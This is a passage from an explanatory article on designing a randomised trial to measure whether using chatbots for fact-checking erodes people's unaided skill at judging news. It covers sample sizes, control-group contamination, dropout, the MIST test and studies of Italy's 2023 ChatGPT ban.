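The results depend as much on what the control group does during the year without AI as on what the chatbots do. If researchers made this group check five claims a week by hand, it would get far more practice than most people do, and the chatbot users would seem to have lost skill by comparison. It would be fairer to send every group the same news posts each week and let people choose which ones to check. The control group could use search engines and fact-checking sites or ask friends. This would measure how much skill chatbot users lose compared with people who check claims as usual, which is what someone deciding whether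 to use a chatbot wants to know.

Each unaided test should contain equal numbers of true and false items, so that researchers can use d′ to separate people's ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". To match tests for difficulty, researchers could first try the items on people outside the trial, then give different participants different selections from a large pool. For half of each test, participants should be allowed to search the web with AI tools blocked, so that researchers can also detect any change in how well they search.

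Paying a bonus for correct answers on a random half of the items would help distinguish skill from effort. If former chatbot users match the control group on the bonus items but do worse on the others, they still have the skill but aren't always using it. If they do worse on both, lost skill is more likely, although a small bonus may not be enough to make everyone try.

The assisted test should also include some wrong answers from the AI, to see whether people catch them. Researchers would have to plant these errors deliberately, keep them away from health and voting, and tell participants the truth before they leave the session. Because this debriefing will probably make people watch the chatbot more closely, the planted errors should appear only in the final assisted test. With two errors among 20 items and 140 people per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference between groups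 in the share of errors caught only if it was about 11 percentage points or more.

Test scores also don't show whether people check claims unprompted. With participants' consent, a browser extension could record whether they open the source of a post, search for its claim or look for an earlier copy of a picture. The woman with the photograph of the closed bank might score well on every test and still have stopped looking things up. Someone whose scores haven't improved might end up believing fewer false things because she checks twice as often as before.

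### How many people it would take

Suppose researchers want to detect a 5-point difference in unaided accuracy between two groups. They accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s² + p(1 − p) / k) / D²

Here D is the difference to be detected (0.05), p is average accuracy, s is the standard deviation of true skill between people, and k is the number of items each person judges. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The term p(1 − p) / k is the variance in one person's score due to chance, which shrinks as each person judges more items. If average accuracy is 60% and s is 10 percentage points, the formula gives these results.

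| Items per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 4 | About 440 |
| 10 | About 210 |
| 20 | About 140 |
| 50 | About 90 |
| Unlimited | About 60 |

Testing each person on 20 items instead of 4 cuts the number of people needed by two-thirds. Lengthening the test further helps less, because people differ in skill and a longer test doesn't reduce that variation. A comparison of two groups the size of the MIT study's, with 67 people judging four items each, would reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

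The assumed 10-point spread may be too low. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023) presents a standard test of 20 headlines. In the first sample, the average score was 15.71, with a standard deviation of 3.35, or nearly 17 percentage points. Some of that spread is luck, and removing it leaves a true spread of about 14 points. That would raise the number of people needed per group for a 20-item test from 140 to about 200. Testing everyone at the start and adjusting for those scores would cut the number by a third, to about 130, because MIST scores eight to nine months apart had a correlation of 0.58.

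The trial would need 980 people at the end, in seven groups of 140. When Maertens and colleagues invited 409 people back after eight months, 225 (55%) took part. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 1,800 people to end with 980.

Even this trial could miss a loss that matters. If people score 60% on a test where guessing scores 50%, a fall of 5 points halves their margin over chance. Detecting a fall of 2 points would take over six times as many people, about 860 in each group. A result of "no significant difference" should therefore come with a confidence interval, so that readers can see how large a loss the trial has not ruled out.

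### What could go wrong

A news claim that tests people's judgment in March may be common knowledge by June, so researchers can't write a year's worth of tests in advance. They can solve most of this problem by giving every group the same fresh claims in the same week, since the comparison that matters is between groups. A harder problem is that often nobody has yet established whether the newest claims are true. Researchers could avoid this by taking their own photographs and writing true and false captions for them, though these items might lack the political charge of real rumours.

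People in the control group may use AI anyway. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) shows that researchers can prevent this in a short study. Researchers randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to a group that was allowed to use AI or one that wasn't, and monitored them through proctors, ChatGPT logs and the students' own reports. In the first session, about 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, compared with almost none of the others. But the study had only two supervised sessions, about a week apart, and researchers can't supervise 1,800 people at home for a year. Many search engines also show AI summaries whether users want them or not.

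Suppose 80% of people in the chatbot groups and 30% of the control group use AI regularly. The difference in use is then 50 percentage points, half of what the researchers intended, so a true 5-point loss would appear as 2.5 points, and the trial would need four times as many people to detect it. Dropping the controls who used AI could bias the result, because they may have been the people who found checking hardest. Researchers should compare the groups as assigned and report how much each one used AI.

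Dropout can hide a loss of skill. Suppose a year with the verdict chatbot lowers average unaided accuracy from 60% to 55%, and the weakest fifth of its users leave the study when the chatbot is taken away. If skill has a standard deviation of 10 points, those who stay would average about 58.5%, so the measured drop would be 1.5 points instead of 5. Paying participants mainly for the final tests could reduce dropout, and comparing the starting scores of those who left and those who stayed could help reveal this bias.

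The tests give people practice, which could prevent the loss of skill that researchers are trying to measure. Someone who takes five unaided tests of 20 items has judged 100 claims on her own, perhaps more than she would otherwise have judged all year. Repeatedly rating headlines seemed to prolong the benefits of the game Bad News. To check for this effect, researchers could give everyone the first and last tests but give the ones in between only to a random part of each group. They could also withhold the answers until the trial is over.

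AI models also change. Wang and Baiocchi assume an aid that stays fixed throughout the trial and gives a single recommendation, and they note that large language models do neither. A chatbot's answers depend on how the user phrases the question, and it may adapt to the user over time. Researchers could freeze one version and switch off its memory of past conversations, but by the end they would be testing an outdated chatbot. If they update it instead, they should update it for every group on the same day. Even then, the late-start group would use only the newest version, while the full-year group would have formed its habits with older ones, so the measured habituation effect would partly reflect the change of model.

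Participants can influence one another too. If a husband has the chatbot and his wife is in the control group, she may ask him to check claims for her. Recruiting one person per household would make this less likely.

### Standardised tests

Misinformation researchers often write their own test items, which makes it hard to compare studies. Maertens and colleagues developed the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST) to fix this. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to generate false headlines, and took true ones from outlets rated highly for accuracy. They chose 20 headlines from a pool of 413, ten true and ten false, and also made a short version with eight. The test gives separate scores for recognising real news, recognising fake news, and leaning towards distrust or gullibility. It has norms for the United States and Britain, so researchers can tell whether their volunteers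 are unusually good or bad at the task.

These features make it a good test to give at the start of a long trial, but a poor measure of the results at the end. One of the four true headlines in the short version is "Hyatt Will Remove Small Bottles from Hotel Bathrooms by 2021". Another true headline, in the full test, says that support for legal marijuana in the US was steady in the past year, without saying which year. People reading these now have to judge whether they were once true, which is a different skill from judging current news.

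Repeating the same headlines would also let people remember them, and switching to another version of the MIST may not help. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which used two versions of the test to train and evaluate language models, notes that the later version draws on the same pool of items as the first. A trial that used one version at the start and the other at the end would therefore not test people on wholly new claims.

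The way Maertens and colleagues selected headlines also limits the test. Four experts sorted the 413 candidates into real and fake, and the researchers kept only those that at least three had sorted correctly. That removes ambiguous items, but it probably favours real headlines that look real and false ones that look false. Several of the false ones are general conspiracy claims, such as that government officials have manipulated the weather to cause storms. People can reject these because of what they already believe about governments, without checking anything. None of them resembles the photograph of the closed bank, which looks ordinary and might be genuine or fake. A long trial could use the MIST to compare its participants with other samples, and new items to measure the effect of AI.

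### Bans and outages

When a chatbot suddenly becomes unavailable, researchers can study people who have lost access without taking it away themselves. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Economists have studied the ban by comparing how activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, changed in Italy and in other European countries. This method is called difference-in-differences.

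Studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban reached conflicting results on productivity. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed over 36,000 users for four working days on either side of the ban. Experienced programmers' overall output didn't change much, while less experienced ones produced more and better work without ChatGPT. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), used about 8,000 professional users and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% for two business days before recovering. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 users over four months and found that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4%, with novices benefiting most from having ChatGPT.

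The studies reach opposite conclusions about beginners. Some disagreement is expected because they used different samples, periods and measures of output, but opposite conclusions show the risk of relying on a single natural experiment. The ban also didn't block all access to AI. People could still use other tools, including the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they were unlikely to have affected the results much.

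Even a cleaner ban would not isolate the skilling effect, because it compares people who have just lost the AI with people who still have it. That difference, Y(1, 0) − Y(1, 1), equals λ − τ. In the invented example at the start, accuracy would drop by 29 points when the chatbot disappeared, 24 from losing its help and 5 from lost skill. To separate the two, researchers need people who never used the AI, and in everyday life those people differ from users in many other ways. Italian programmers also had access to ChatGPT for only about four months, which leaves little time for a skill to fade.

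Bonabi and colleagues found that people took up new programming languages 8.4% less during the ban. This suggests that ChatGPT helps people try unfamiliar things, which is evidence against the assumption that AI always discourages learning. But using a language with ChatGPT's help doesn't show that someone could use it alone.

Researchers could check whether people who regularly use Grok for fact-checking share more false posts than usual during an outage. An outage of a few hours would mostly show how much they had depended on Grok that day. A longer ban would be more informative if researchers started testing the same users and non-users before it began and kept testing them after access returned.

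### Why surveys can't settle the cause

Much of the public concern about AI and thinking comes from surveys. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain, recruited through social media, and found that those who used AI more had lower critical thinking scores. The scores were based partly on people's descriptions of their own thinking.

The pattern has at least three possible explanations. Using AI may weaken critical thinking, people who find such thinking difficult may turn to AI more often, or something else may affect both. Age could be such a factor, since the youngest participants used AI the most and had the lowest scores. Education could be another, since more educated participants used AI less and scored higher. Gerlich adjusted for some of these factors, but no adjustment can show which came first when participants are surveyed only once. The finding that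 cognitive offloading explains part of the link has the same limitation, because it rests on the assumption that AI use causes offloading and offloading weakens thinking.

The article's figures also need to be read with care. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. A table that the article describes as showing how critical thinking varies with AI use has no entry for AI use. In September 2025 the journal published a correction by Gerlich because one table had duplicated another. According to the correction, the conclusions were unaffected.

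*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly, asking them to describe tasks they had done with it. The participants gave 936 usable examples and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. On the whole, they felt that thinking critically took less effort with AI.

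The survey by Lee and colleagues is useful evidence about how people experience working with AI, but it describes handing mental work to AI during a task, not ability afterwards. It did not test skill, include people who don't use AI, or follow anyone over time. Participants' confidence in the AI may also have been justified. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a routine email has little reason to think hard about the result.

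Following people for longer doesn't solve the problem by itself. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, but the surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom joined or left between surveys, and there was no control group. The study also reports accuracy of 95.2% on the easiest maths problem and 47.8% on the hardest, but this difference doesn't measure change over time. Hümmer and colleagues say that establishing cause would take randomised trials.
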